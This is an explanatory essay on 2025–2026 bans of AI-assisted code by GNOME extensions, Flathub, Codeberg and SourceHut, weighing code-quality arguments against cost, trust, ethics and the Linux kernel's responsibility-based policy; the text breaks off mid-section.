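# Can code quality justify a platform ban on AI-assisted code?

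## Which platforms have banned AI-assisted code, and why

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can write computer code from a description in ordinary language. AI-assisted code is code that such a model wrote or helped to write, from one completed line to a whole program. Between December 2025 and September 2026, four platforms that store or distribute software restricted AI-assisted code: the GNOME extensions site, Flathub, Codeberg and SourceHut. All four serve free and open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on.

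Bad code is only part of the reason the platforms gave for these bans. GNOME's reviewer complained about the code, but Codeberg and SourceHut wrote mostly about money, labour, trust and politics. SourceHut's staff said openly that quality was a side issue for them.

### Hosts, catalogues and projects

Programmers keep a program's files and the record of every change to them in a repository. A code host is a service that stores repositories and offers tools for working on them. GitHub is the best-known, and Codeberg and SourceHut are much smaller alternatives. Someone who wants to change a program that belongs to others usually sends a pull request, which is a proposed change for the program's maintainers to inspect. Maintainers decide what goes into a program and look after it. If they accept the change, they merge it into the program.

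Many hosts also offer automated builds, often called continuous integration (CI). After each change, the host's computers assemble the program from its source files and run its tests. This is convenient for the programmer, but it uses processor time and disk space that someone else may be paying for.

A code host stores what people upload, and its staff do not normally read it. At a catalogue, such as the GNOME extensions site or Flathub, reviewers look at each program before offering it to users. A project is a program and the people who work on it. When they merge a change, they become responsible for correcting and extending it, perhaps for years.

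The damage bad code does depends on where it ends up. On a code host, a bad program takes up space but affects only the people who choose to use it. In a catalogue, it takes up reviewers' time, and if they approve it, users will install it because they trust the review. If it is merged into a project, the maintainers have to deal with it. So the same finding about quality might justify a strict rule in one project but do very little to justify a ban across a whole code host, where thousands of projects have maintainers who can set their own rules.

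### From one completed line to a whole program

The platforms' bans cover different degrees of AI assistance. Completion is the lightest form. The model suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. With a chat assistant, the programmer describes a problem, gets back a function or a file, and decides what to copy into the program. A coding agent edits the files itself, runs commands and tests, reads the error messages, tries again, and submits the result with little human input.

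Vibe coding means producing software by prompting a model and accepting the result with little or no reading of the code. Agents make this easy, but a programmer can also do it by pasting code from a chat window, or can use an agent and read every line it writes. A limit on how much code a model may write will therefore exclude some code that a person has studied closely. A program written entirely by a model may still be allowed under a rule that requires the author to understand the code.

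### GNOME extensions, December 2025

GNOME is a desktop environment for Linux, and its extensions are small JavaScript programs that change how the desktop looks or behaves. Reviewers read every extension submitted to the official site. Javad Rahmatzadeh, one of the reviewers, explained the new rule in a December 2025 blog post. Some days he spent more than six hours reviewing over 15,000 lines of code and answering questions from the community. He was pleased that many new extensions had arrived in the previous two months, but some of the developers were using AI without understanding what it had produced.

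What gave it away was a habit of wrapping code in unnecessary protection. JavaScript has a construction called try-catch: the program tries to run some code, and if the code fails, the catch part deals with the error. It is useful where something might really fail. Rahmatzadeh kept finding it where nothing would. When an extension removes one of its components, it often has to call a cleanup routine, `destroy`, that the component inherits from its parent. The post has an example of the code he was seeing. Put into plain words, it runs like this:

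```
to clean up:
    try this:
        if the parent has a cleanup routine:
            run it
    if an error occurs:
        print the error as a warning
```

And this is all that the job requires:

```
to clean up:
    run the parent's cleanup routine
```

The longer version checks that the parent has a cleanup routine, though the developer already knows it does, and then guards against an error when calling it. When Rahmatzadeh asked developers where these blocks came from, they told him that AI had generated them.

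The longer version works, but it is poor code because a reviewer has to read nine lines of JavaScript instead of three and wonder what the precautions are for. It could also hide problems, since the program would print a warning and carry on if the cleanup ever failed. Rahmatzadeh's own complaint was about reviewing. He wrote that once a bad practice gets into one package, it turns up in others, and that this had already lengthened the wait for everyone. He didn't say how many packages were involved or compare their problems with the mistakes people make unaided. His post is therefore good evidence of the problems a reviewer faced, but much weaker evidence about AI-assisted code in general.

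Under the rule, reviewers reject packages whose unnecessary code indicates that a model generated them. Rudra, in *No AI Slops! GNOME Now Forbids Vibe Coded Extensions*, lists the other signs: inconsistent style, calls to nonexistent APIs, comments that serve as prompts for a model, and anything else that indicates AI-generated code. That last criterion is broad enough to exclude a well-written extension that only looks generated. Developers may still use AI to learn and to complete code, but Notebookcheck reported that they must design and engineer the extension themselves.

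Rahmatzadeh also wrote that AI would surely generate very high-quality code in the future, and that the restriction was meant to last until then. None of the other three platforms tied its ban so directly to the state of the technology. If models stopped writing this sort of padding, most of his stated reason for the ban would no longer apply.

GNOME's catalogue has not traditionally vouched for the correctness of extensions. According to an older page of GNOME's *Review Guidelines*, reviewers check extensions carefully for malicious code and security risks, "but not for bugs or issues", and testing is the developer's responsibility. Reviewers still need to follow the code, because they can't rule out malicious behaviour in a program they don't understand. Unnecessary code makes that check harder even when it causes no bugs.

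It's FOSS's *AI Slop Keeps Flooding GNOME Extensions* reports that months after the rule was introduced, the review queue was still full of generated extensions with the same faults. In July 2026 Rahmatzadeh wrote instructions for the models themselves in *An Open Letter to AI for Generating GNOME Shell Extensions*. They are now part of the official best practices, and developers can download them as a file to give to a model. He traced many of the redundant checks to models writing code for several versions of GNOME at once, so he instructed them to target a single version. Much of the remaining advice is meant to help reviewers. Code that removes an old timer should sit right next to the code that creates the new one, because reviewers struggle to check that the cleanup happens when the two are 200 lines apart. Extremely large files can also make the review page freeze.

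The letter also states that anyone who publishes on the site agrees to maintain the extension for GNOME's users, so an author who cannot read or debug JavaScript should keep a generated extension for personal use. This is a demand on the author, and it would make just as much sense if the author had copied the code from a friend.

### Flathub, May 2026

Flathub, a catalogue of Linux applications, has a much stricter rule than GNOME's. GamingOnLinux's *Flathub moves to ban nearly all apps and submissions* (2026) reprints the text. The rule bars applications that contain AI-generated or AI-assisted code, documentation or other content, and it bars submitters from using AI tools or agents to prepare or open the submission. Reviewers can reject submissions that break the rule without further review, and repeat offenders risk a permanent ban. Mature, well-maintained projects may get an exception.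 Applications already on Flathub stay available.

Bart Piotrowski, a Flathub developer, explained the background in a social media post quoted by GamingOnLinux. He thought language models were inevitable and potentially useful, and his reluctance had kept the earlier wording milder. He had hoped to see more applications whose developers had made some effort beyond prompting an agent. Instead, within a single month, he saw a sharp rise in unpleasant exchanges with people who felt entitled to have their software accepted. "I'm tired," he wrote. His objection to low effort is partly a complaint about quality, but he changed his mind because of how the submitters behaved.

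Under Flathub's exception for mature projects, a large application whose experienced developers use AI every day might be accepted, while a newcomer's first program with a few AI-completed lines might be rejected. The reviewers are in effect using a project's record to judge whether someone will maintain it.

### Codeberg, July 2026

Codeberg is a nonprofit code host that runs on donations and belongs to an association whose members vote on its policies. In a vote that closed on 22 July 2026, they chose to prohibit vibe-coded projects by 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions. Just under 70% of the votes cast were in favor, and Codeberg put turnout at around half of its active members. In a separate vote, the members promised never to train AI models on users' code or data.

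Under the new clause in Codeberg's Terms of Use, quoted by Borisov in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*, users "must not share projects that mostly consist of code written by 'generative AI'-tools", such as Claude and OpenAI Codex. The clause bans these projects because their copyright status is unclear and because they have "little safeguards to ensure that they do not include harmful code". The second reason is the closest the Terms come to an argument from quality.

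Because the rule says "mostly", a project that people write and run can accept an occasional contribution from a model without breaking it, as OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026) points out. But Borisov notes that the rule has no exception for code that a person has since reviewed. Someone who had a model write most of a program and then checked every line would still be in breach. Codeberg has not explained how to measure "mostly".

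The informal guidelines in Codeberg's announcement show more clearly than the clause which projects the moderators have in mind. A project is unlikely to be affected if an active community maintains it or if it has a significant history from before language models. Maintainers who accepted generated contributions from others, knowingly or not, are also unlikely to be affected, as long as the project does not otherwise rely heavily on AI. Side projects that use few resources and custom scripts that would never have found a community anyway are discouraged but probably safe.

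Projects may no longer be welcome if agents create them autonomously, if people write and maintain them with heavy use of models, or if they are tools closely tied to language models. The same applies to users who send generated contributions to projects that forbid them, and to projects that take up significantly more storage or build time than the people involved could have used working by hand.

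In both lists, Codeberg sorts projects by community, history and resource use, not by code quality. A small, badly written script can stay, while a well-written program may have to leave if one person and an agent produced it and it uses a lot of disk space. These criteria fit the reasons in the rest of the announcement.

The first of these is cost. Codeberg described projects with a single developer and almost no users that consume at least as many resources as some of the largest community projects on the site, through constant changes, heavy automated testing and big, frequent releases. Storage has also become much more expensive. A type of drive that Codeberg bought for €700 some years ago now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock, which Codeberg blames on AI companies' demand for hardware.

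This is a real problem for a charity with its own servers, but the price of drives adds to the cost of every wasteful project, including those people wrote by hand. To show that AI-assisted projects are the main source of waste, Codeberg would have to publish figures for how much storage and build time they use, and the announcement has none. The announcement also describes heavy load from crawlers that AI companies use to collect code for training, which a ban on uploading generated code will not reduce.

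The other reasons concern people. Maintainers have more work because contributors, often with good intentions, send low-effort generated changes that take a long time to review. It has become harder to tell which projects have experienced developers behind them. Trust has suffered in both directions. People who wrote their own bug reports are accused of using a model, while others instruct their models to hide signs of their use. Codeberg fears that collaboration will become less rewarding as a result, so that more people generate single-use programs for themselves and fewer improve the software they share. Another concern is that some free software licences require modified versions to stay free, but a model that has learned from the code can produce a version without that condition.

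Codeberg objects that no one wrote or maintains the code. This partly concerns quality, since abandoned software gets worse with time and nobody corrects it, but Codeberg does not claim in the announcement that the code has more defects than other code.

Codeberg does not plan to look for violations and will not carry out mass deletions. Its moderators will not spend much effort on automatic scanning and intend to work out the details case by case.

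### SourceHut, from September 2026

SourceHut is a code host whose users pay according to their means. From 10 September 2026, it prohibits new projects from including "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs", according to its announcement. The ban also covers other generative AI. SourceHut's staff had been considering limits on AI for some time, although Codeberg made its announcement first. They consulted users and found broad support, but made the decision themselves.

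The ban covers any AI assistance in producing source code, artwork, problem reports or emails, not just work done mostly by AI. As written, it applies even to a single line of code completed by AI. It also excludes software that has generative AI features or directly helps people use generative AI, even if a person wrote all of it by hand. Arguments about the quality of AI-assisted code can't justify that part of the rule.

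The word "original" exempts copies of outside projects. The maintainers of Linux accept AI-assisted code under their own rules, so Linux could not make SourceHut its main home, but a Linux contributor can still keep a personal copy of the whole system there and prepare changes in it. SourceHut discourages private uses of AI but allows them. A programmer may ask a model questions, or have it review code or look for security holes, and then write the code personally. Existing projects that used AI in the past can stay if they adopt a compatible policy for future work. Those that want to keep using AI have to leave, but there is no fixed deadline, and the staff offer to help them move and are open to exceptions.

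SourceHut will enforce the ban on an honour system, just as it already gives free service to people who say they can't afford it, without asking for proof. The staff will not run detection tools or look for covert use, but they will suspend an account if they find out that its owner has lied to them.

SourceHut's reasons start with resources, much as Codeberg's do. It says vibe-coded projects tend to have complicated automated builds, large amounts of code and very frequent changes, and that their owners often abandon them after using all that capacity. SourceHut published no measurements either. But the staff wrote that the rationale was "more about politics and ethics than anything else". They object that AI companies took open-source code without regard for its licences and now charge people to use what they made from it. Climate change is their biggest concern, and they compare the electricity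 demand of planned AI infrastructure with that of India. They also cite inequality, exploited labour and surveillance. One sentence near the end mentions that low-quality contributions exhaust maintainers.

In the announcement, SourceHut's staff also acknowledge that language models find real bugs, including security bugs, that this has made open-source software more robust, and that many programmers report good results writing code with them. They banned AI assistance anyway. Their main argument does not depend on code quality, though evidence that AI-assisted code is terrible would strengthen their case slightly.

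| Platform | What the ban covers | How it is enforced | Weight of quality among the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNOME extensions (catalogue) | Extensions with signs that a model generated them; learning and code completion allowed | Reviewers read every submission and reject on visible signs | High: unnecessary code and bad practices that slow down review |
| Flathub (catalogue) | Any AI-generated or AI-assisted content, and automated submissions; exceptions for mature projects | Reviewers can reject without further review; permanent bans for repeat offenders | Moderate: low effort, together with the behaviour of submitters |
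| Codeberg (code host) | Projects that consist mostly of generated code | Moderators judge case by case, with little scanning | Low: a mention of harmful code, behind costs, review burden and trust |
| SourceHut (code host) | Any AI assistance in original content, and software that facilitates generative AI | Honour system; suspension for deception | Very low: one concern among many, behind politics and ethics |

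Code quality matters most where reviewers have to read the code. The people who run Codeberg and SourceHut see a repository mainly in terms of its storage, its builds and whether it has a community. One could still defend their bans on grounds of quality, but they made a different argument.

### What counts as quality

"Quality" covers several things, and code can be good in one way and bad in another. Correctness means that the program does what it should. An extension that calls a nonexistent programming interface is incorrect, and the error is usually obvious as soon as that line runs. Security means that an attacker can't make the program do harm. A program can be correct in everyday use and still be insecure, because ordinary users don't send it the hostile input an attacker would. Codeberg's remark about harmful code concerns security.

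Maintainability is harder to define. ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, defines it as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. The standard divides it into modularity, reusability, analysability (how easily someone can find the cause of a fault or foresee the effect of a change), modifiability and testability. GNOME's try-catch example is a failure of maintainability because the extension runs properly but the next person has more code to read and understand. Because the definition assumes a program has maintainers, it barely applies to one that someone generated for private use and will soon discard.

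Tests are small programs that developers write to check the main one, and automated builds run them after each change. They are part of the code, and maintainers use them to find out whether the rest of it works. A test that only confirms what the program already does, mistakes included, will pass every time without showing whether the program works correctly.

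## The case for a ban on quality grounds

None of the four platforms published a complete argument from quality, though GNOME's reviewer came close. The maintainers of individual open-source projects have written more about it, because they are the ones who read the code. Put together, their reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. AI-assisted code is on average worse than code people write unaided, or it is worse than it looks.
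2. Models make code cheap to produce but not cheap to review, so the effort behind a submission no longer shows that its author took care.
3. The cost of poor code falls on people other than its author.
4. No narrower rule would protect those people as well as a ban.

If all four hold, a project or platform is right to ban AI-assisted code.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Premise 3 combines a factual claim about who spends the time with a judgement that it is unfair for strangers to impose that burden. Premise 4 is also partly empirical, since researchers could measure whether a milder rule keeps out as much bad code as a ban does. But a ban also turns away careful people who use a model well, and measurement can't settle how many of them a project may turn away to save its reviewers an hour.

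### What maintainers say they receive

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids code and prose from a language model, as well as using one to translate, correct grammar, brainstorm or find bugs. Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, called AI-assisted contributions "invariably garbage" in *Zig 2026* (2026), an interview for the JetBrains podcast. He said they have negative value because they take up the time of a small team that already had more than 200 pull requests waiting.

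Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, writes in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026) that some AI-assisted contributions contained so many invented details that they wouldn't compile into a working program. Others were first-time pull requests 10,000 lines long. Many looked fine until reviewers asked about them, and the replies then made it clear that the contributor was passing the questions to a model and sending back its mistakes. Some of these contributors had said they used no model.

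Code that doesn't compile is easy to reject, since an automated build can catch it before anyone reads it. Plausible submissions take reviewers far more time. Kelley said his team may go through several rounds of review before realising that the author doesn't understand the code and that it will never be good enough. The case for a ban therefore depends more on how hard the flaws in AI-assisted code are to spot than on how bad the code is.

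postmarketOS, a Linux-based operating system for phones, used to make the same point about the tools themselves. An older policy, postmarketOS's *Contributing / AI Policy*, strongly advised against language models because they often failed to produce correct output and the problems "may not be immediately obvious". After a hackathon in early 2026, the developers decided to turn this advice into a clear prohibition, as LWN's *postmarketOS FOSDEM 2026 and hackathon recap* reports. The current text, postmarketOS's *AI Policy*, starts with ethical objections such as energy use and exploited labour. It no longer includes the sentence about incorrect output. Its remaining complaints about quality concern authors who don't understand, test or accurately describe their changes.

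This testimony comes from people who read a lot of submissions, so it deserves some weight. But none of them counted how many unaided submissions were also bad, and the people who send AI-assisted code to a well-known project do not represent everyone who uses AI. In the same interview, Kelley praised the very high quality of the code in Ghostty, a terminal program written in Zig, and mentioned that its creator uses AI extensively to write it. So "invariably garbage" can only describe what strangers send to Zig. Cro says much the same, calling the submissions a misuse of the tool. Experience also differs on other projects. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library now involve AI and finds that the fixes are mostly "in the right ballpark".

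### Effort as a signal

An influential statement of premise 2 comes from Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of Ghostty. He wrote in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (January 2026) that coding agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on low-effort contributions. Writing even a bad change used to take about an evening, and most people who didn't care much never finished one. Hashimoto put the increase in bad submissions at "10x if not more", but this is an impression, since he gave no counts.

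Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, turn this idea into a model of review as an investment under uncertainty. A maintainer has to spend time on a submission before knowing whether it is any good, and there is never enough time for all of them. Effort used to help maintainers choose because it was a costly signal, one that people are unlikely to send unless they are serious. A plausible change was more likely to be worth merging if someone had worked through an unfamiliar program to produce it. Even if the change was weak, its author had shown enough interest to be worth teaching. With an AI model, a person can produce the change, its description, the tests and the replies to reviewers with almost no effort, so these no longer reveal much about the author.

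Robles and German's condition is that the expected value of a contribution should exceed the expected cost of reviewing it. A simplified version, with everything measured in hours of a maintainer's time, looks like this:

```
p × V + q × F > c
```

Here p is the chance that the submission is good, V is the value of a good submission, q is the chance that the author will become a regular contributor, F is the value of that person's later work, and c is the effort the review takes. Code that takes little effort to produce lowers p and q but leaves c unchanged.

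This can hurt a project even when it receives more good work than before. Suppose a project used to get 100 submissions a year, 40 of them good. Once models become common, it gets 300, 60 of them good. Each submission takes an hour to review.

| Invented example | Submissions | Good ones | Review hours per good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before models | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| After models | 300 | 60 | 5 |
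| The 200 additional submissions alone | 200 | 20 | 10 |

If the maintainers can find 300 hours, they end up with 20 more good changes than before, at ten hours each. That may still be worthwhile if the changes are hard to write. But if they have only 100 hours and can't tell which submissions are good without reading them, they will read a third of the submissions and find about 20 good ones, half as many as before, leaving the other 40 unread. A ban that everyone obeyed would get them back to 40 good changes, assuming that the additional submissions were the AI-assisted ones.

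The case for a ban is therefore much stronger where reviewers are already short of time. It also depends on the share of good submissions falling. If 300 had arrived with 120 good ones among them, reviewers would still have spent 2.5 hours for each good one. The share can fall without models making anyone's code worse, because people who would never have submitted anything now do. Assuming one hour per submission is also a simplification, since a reviewer can reject some in seconds while others take days of discussion.

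### Betting on the contributor

Cro's main argument for Zig's ban is about what contributors will do in the future. He writes that making a change often takes a maintainer less effort than helping a newcomer improve theirs. Zig's team helps anyway, because people contribute most to a project later, once they know the program and the team trusts them. He calls this "contributor poker", after the saying that in poker "you play the person, not the cards". One of his examples is Frank Denis, whose work on Zig's cryptography he considers extremely valuable.

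For a first pull request, V is often smaller than c, so reviewing it is worthwhile only because of q × F. Kelley thinks people who rely on AI learn nothing from the review and will never join the core team, so q is practically zero for them. Cro is a little more careful. He accepts that a valid contributor could use a model, but thinks it would be "simply irrational" to bet on such a contributor while so many others don't carry the same risk.

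This reasoning works for Zig because the project has more willing contributors than its team can handle. Since the team has to turn some people away anyway, even a modest difference between two groups of contributors is a reason to prefer one. A small project that gets three pull requests a year doesn't have to turn anyone away, and would lose more by refusing one.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called Cro's essay the best case he had seen for a blanket ban. As he reads it, even a perfect AI-assisted pull request would not meet Zig's standard, because reviewing it does nothing to develop a new contributor. He has also seen others ask why a maintainer should review a change written mostly by a model instead of asking a model to solve the problem directly. On this reading, the argument does not depend on the quality of the code, and better models would not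 weaken it. But Cro also cares about quality. He wants authors who have looked for the best approach and will still be around to fix any faults found after the merge.

### Who pays for poor code

Unchecked code burdens reviewers first. The maintainers of webpack, a tool that prepares JavaScript programs for browsers, call submissions that their contributors haven't checked "extractive contributions". Reviewing takes a lot of time and energy, as the maintainers explain in their policy, and anyone who submits a model's output without reading it takes that time and energy from them.

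Poor submissions also harm other contributors. Kelley pointed out that while his team was dealing with a worthless submission, the people waiting patiently in the queue got no review. Cro writes that good pull requests to Zig have sometimes gone unread for so long that the project may have lost valuable people. If poor code is accepted, it causes problems for the program's users and for whoever has to repair it.

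The fairness claim here is easy to accept, and it applies equally to anyone who submits careless code written by hand. Hashimoto admits that open-source projects have always received poor submissions and that this "comes with the territory". The complaint is about how many arrive now. It also depends on somebody having to read the code, which is true at a catalogue but not at a code host, where submissions mostly use storage and build time.

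### Whether a narrower rule would do

Kelley supports a total ban because it is simple. If he accepted only good AI-assisted pull requests, he would have to judge which ones were good, and that is the work he wants to avoid. *Zig President Says AI Coding Contributions Are ‘Invariably Garbage’* (2026) quotes him calling a rule against all of them "very easy" to enforce.

The rule is easy to apply to people who admit to using a model, but reviewers have to recognise AI use by everyone else. In a comment that Willison reproduces, Kelley claims that they usually can, because models make different mistakes from people. But he concedes that some AI-assisted changes have got in and that people now rewrite a model's text to disguise it. In the interview he said Zig might need a stronger filter on who gets permission to contribute at all, which would be a different kind of rule and one that Ghostty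 already has.

Hashimoto shares nearly all of Zig's complaints but doesn't ban AI, and Ghostty's contributing guide states that "using AI to write code is fine." His January 2026 rule allowed outsiders to use it only on issues that Ghostty's maintainers had already accepted as worth solving. A later version, Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy*, no longer lists that limit. Contributors must disclose which tool they used and how much of the work it did, and they must be able to explain their changes without its help. Ghostty publicly lists people who submit bad AI-generated work and blocks their future contributions. First-time contributors must also briefly describe their proposed change in their own words and wait for a maintainer to vouch for them. Until then, Ghostty automatically closes any pull request they open.

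Ghostty's maintainers are exempt from its AI policy. They may use AI at their discretion because they have "proven themselves trustworthy to apply good judgment". This exemption makes sense if effort matters as a signal, since a maintainer's record already provides the information that a newcomer's effort used to provide. Concern about the code itself would not justify the exemption, because a maintainer's model writes the same kind of code. The policy reads, "It's the people, not the tools, that are the problem." The ban at Meilisearch, a search engine, similarly covers "external contributions", according to Open Source Says No, a catalogue that listed 22 projects with bans in November 2026.

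Hashimoto supports Zig despite its stricter rule. In June 2026 his family pledged another $400,000 to Zig's foundation. In *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation*, Hashimoto (2026) wrote that his views on AI differ from the foundation's but that projects should be free to set unusual boundaries. His argument supports letting each project choose, and a ban across a whole code host would take that choice away from the projects on it.

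### The reasons in 209 projects' policies

Robles and German also studied how common these reasons are. They combined 118 AI policies that earlier researchers had found among the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub with those from a volunteer's list of 106 projects. After removing 15 duplicates, they had 209 projects, of which 42 prohibit AI-assisted contributions.

The researchers first read the policies of twelve randomly chosen projects by hand, until they found no new characteristics, and made a template for classifying policies from those they had found. They then had the coding agent Claude Code fill in the template for every project. Its answers for the first twelve were close to theirs, but it sometimes put a project in the wrong category, so they checked every case themselves.

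Of the 42 projects with bans, 34 cite the burden on maintainers, 33 cite code quality, and 24 cite copyright. Fifteen mention the requirement that contributors certify their right to submit the code, 15 trust within the community, 14 contributors' learning, and 8 ethics. Only 3 specifically name security, even though harmful code is the one quality concern in Codeberg's clause. Most projects give several reasons. Robles and German sorted the projects by main reason and counted 18 that put quality first, to avoid maintenance work, 16 that worried chiefly about the law, and 8 that objected on ethical grounds. Quality is therefore the most common main reason, but it is the main reason for fewer than half of the bans.

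Robles and German wanted a wide range of views, not a representative sample, and the volunteer's list includes many projects that reject AI. The line between projects that ban AI and projects that regulate it is also blurry. Robles and German illustrate the reasons for bans with quotations from Ghostty, which allows disclosed AI use, and from the media server Jellyfin, which they also quote among the projects that regulate AI. The count of 42 may therefore be off by a few.

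In their figures, all 34 projects that regulate AI without banning it cite code quality and require contributors to understand what they submit. Thirty also cite the burden on maintainers. Projects that ban AI and projects that regulate it thus largely agree about the problem, and worrying about quality doesn't by itself lead a project to a ban. They disagree about premise 4, whether requiring contributors to understand their submissions can protect reviewers well enough.

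Robles and German expect that better models could lead some projects to reconsider their bans, though probably not those that object on ethical grounds. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, has a ban that zyxhere (2025) quoted on a mailing list. It can be revisited if someone makes the case for a tool without "copyright, ethical and quality concerns", so better code would meet only one of the three conditions.

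## The case against a ban, and the case for one on other grounds

Many opponents of these bans agree that maintainers receive a lot of bad AI-assisted code. They argue that reviewers should judge the code itself and hold the person who submitted it responsible, whatever tools that person used. Other people would support a ban even if the code were excellent, because they object to how companies build and run the models or to what the models do to a community.

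### Judging the code and its author

The argument against a ban has three premises. Reviewers can judge code directly, so they don't need a rule about tools. They often can't find out whether the author used a model. And a ban keeps out good work as well as bad.

Linus Torvalds created the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and still has the final say on what goes into it. In a November 2025 message to other kernel developers, Torvalds (2025) wrote that the project's rule should not "treat AI as anything special at all", since they had used automated tools to edit code for ages. He was harsher a year later. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), he sarcastically suggested banning compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, so that developers would have to prove they understood their own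 programs by writing them in assembly, a notation close to those instructions.

The comparison with compilers answers only part of the case for a ban. It shows that relying on a tool doesn't make someone incompetent. But reviewers rarely read a compiler's output, because they can trust it. They have to read what a model produces, and Zig's team complains about having to do so.

The KDE community, which makes a desktop environment and applications for Linux, discussed AI policy in the forum thread *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*. One participant argued that a ban would only encourage skilled users to lie about using AI, because nobody can tell their AI-assisted code from handwritten code. Unskilled users' AI-assisted code is recognizable, but KDE already rejects most of their changes because the code doesn't work or the author can't justify the design.

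Suppose twenty skilled programmers want to contribute to a project with the help of a model, and half of them are honest. If the project bans AI, it loses the ten honest ones and keeps the ten who are willing to lie. The ban may still save time by deterring careless contributors, whose changes someone would otherwise have to read and reject. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how many honest, skilled contributors it loses and how many careless ones it deters.

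Another participant replied that KDE already relies on trust. It can't check whether contributors have copied code from elsewhere, but it still requires them to respect licences. That is a fair answer to the claim that unenforceable rules are useless, but it supports some bans better than others. Copied code can cause a project legal trouble even if it works well. But if a project bans AI only to keep out bad code, a good AI-assisted change does no harm even if the contributor hides the AI use. An honour system therefore makes more sense for people who object to the models themselves.

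Staff at a code host don't normally read the code, so the argument has to be different there. In *Codeberg Divides*, written two days after Codeberg's vote closed, Ronacher (2026) accepts that Codeberg may run its site as it likes. But he wants his infrastructure to be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the open-source software on it, and he thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can do worse at this than a corporation.

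His main complaint is that the word "mostly" makes the rule vague. He could not say what share of his own recent projects a model had written. If a model drafts a function of 40 lines, the programmer rewrites half of them, and the model then shortens the result, the model's share depends on whether one counts the first draft, the last edit or the ideas.

Ronacher would prefer a clearer rule, even a harsher one. If Codeberg wants no involvement from language models, it should say so, which is roughly what SourceHut did a month later. If it objects to spam and excessive resource use, it should write rules against those. A limit on storage or build time would treat wasteful handwritten and generated projects alike, and a host can measure storage and build time without knowing who wrote the code. Such a limit would not address the loss of trust between contributors, which Codeberg also gave as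 a reason.

He predicts that "the center will leave" Codeberg but offers no figures. He also has a stake in the outcome, because he wants GitHub to have serious competition, preferably from associations like Codeberg, and thinks models can help open-source programmers take power back from large corporations.

### The Linux kernel's policy

Linux has put the responsibility position into written rules. Contributors add a Signed-off-by line to their changes to certify that they have the right to submit them. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person submitting the change must review all the generated code, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it.

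The same page has instructions for models that look for bugs. For anything beyond a trivial bug, the model must try to demonstrate the problem before reporting it. It must also write a fix, test it, drop it if it fails, and disclose anything it could not test. The stated reason is that maintainers "currently waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes. The model must leave the result with a person and never send anything itself.

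A companion page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers any contribution in which a tool created a meaningful amount of the content. It exempts small aids such as spelling correction and the completion of names. Contributors should explain which tools they used, which parts of the change the tools affected, and how they tested the change. If most of the code came from a few prompts, they should include the prompts. They must understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and if they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

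The kernel project as a whole refuses to ban AI, but it leaves individual maintainers free to take AI use into account. They may treat a generated change like any other, put it behind human-written work in the queue, or reject it outright. This allows much stricter treatment than Torvalds's remarks suggest.

The kernel's attempt to label AI-assisted changes supports the premise that reviewers often can't know how code was written. An earlier version of *AI Coding Assistants* asked contributors to add an Assisted-by tag naming the agent and model version. A later version asked only for the word "LLM". Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that the maintainers decided to drop the tag at a summit in Prague on 8 October 2026.

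According to Linuxiac's report on the proposal, about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, had the tag, but developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others left the tag out on purpose. Kernel developer Vlastimil Babka had already written in July that enforcement was impossible because people could deny using a model (quoted in a mailing-list reply by Stoakes, 2026). This is as much a problem for milder rules that rely on disclosure as it is for bans.

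Despite Slashdot's headline, contributors should still describe their tools in the text that accompanies a change, but the permanent record will no longer carry a uniform label. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to find out whether a model introduced them. Losing the label also makes it harder to compare AI-assisted code with other code, although comparisons based on it would have been unreliable anyway because so many contributors left it out.

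The 10% figure amounts to roughly 1,850 changes that the kernel's maintainers accepted for a single release, which gives some idea of what a ban would exclude. The practice seems to be growing quickly, since *AI in Linux* (DeVault, 2026) counted just over 1,200 tagged changes between September 2025 and July 2026. A rule like Zig's would have barred nearly all of the 1,850, although some authors would have written the same change by hand. A maintainer's approval also does not prove that a change has no defects.

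One of Torvalds's own changes shows how the policy is supposed to work. In October 2026 he posted a fix for an old bottleneck that slows Linux down when many processors read the same file. The coding agent Claude Code wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation under his direction. He ran the speed tests himself and measured a 23-fold improvement in an artificial benchmark, but warned that real workloads would gain far less. According to reports collected by Slashdot, reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations happen in an unlucky order, and raised concerns about how the code released memory. Torvalds handed further development to a colleague who had worked on the same problem.

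Supporters of the responsibility position can point out that nobody needed a ban to catch the fault. But it took kernel experts to find it, in code that another expert had directed. A volunteer maintaining a small library alone might have missed it and merged the code.

### What 281 policies allow

A systematic count does not support the claim by Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, that most open-source projects have "firmly banished or heavily curtailed" contributions from language models. That claim can give the impression that Linux is an exception.

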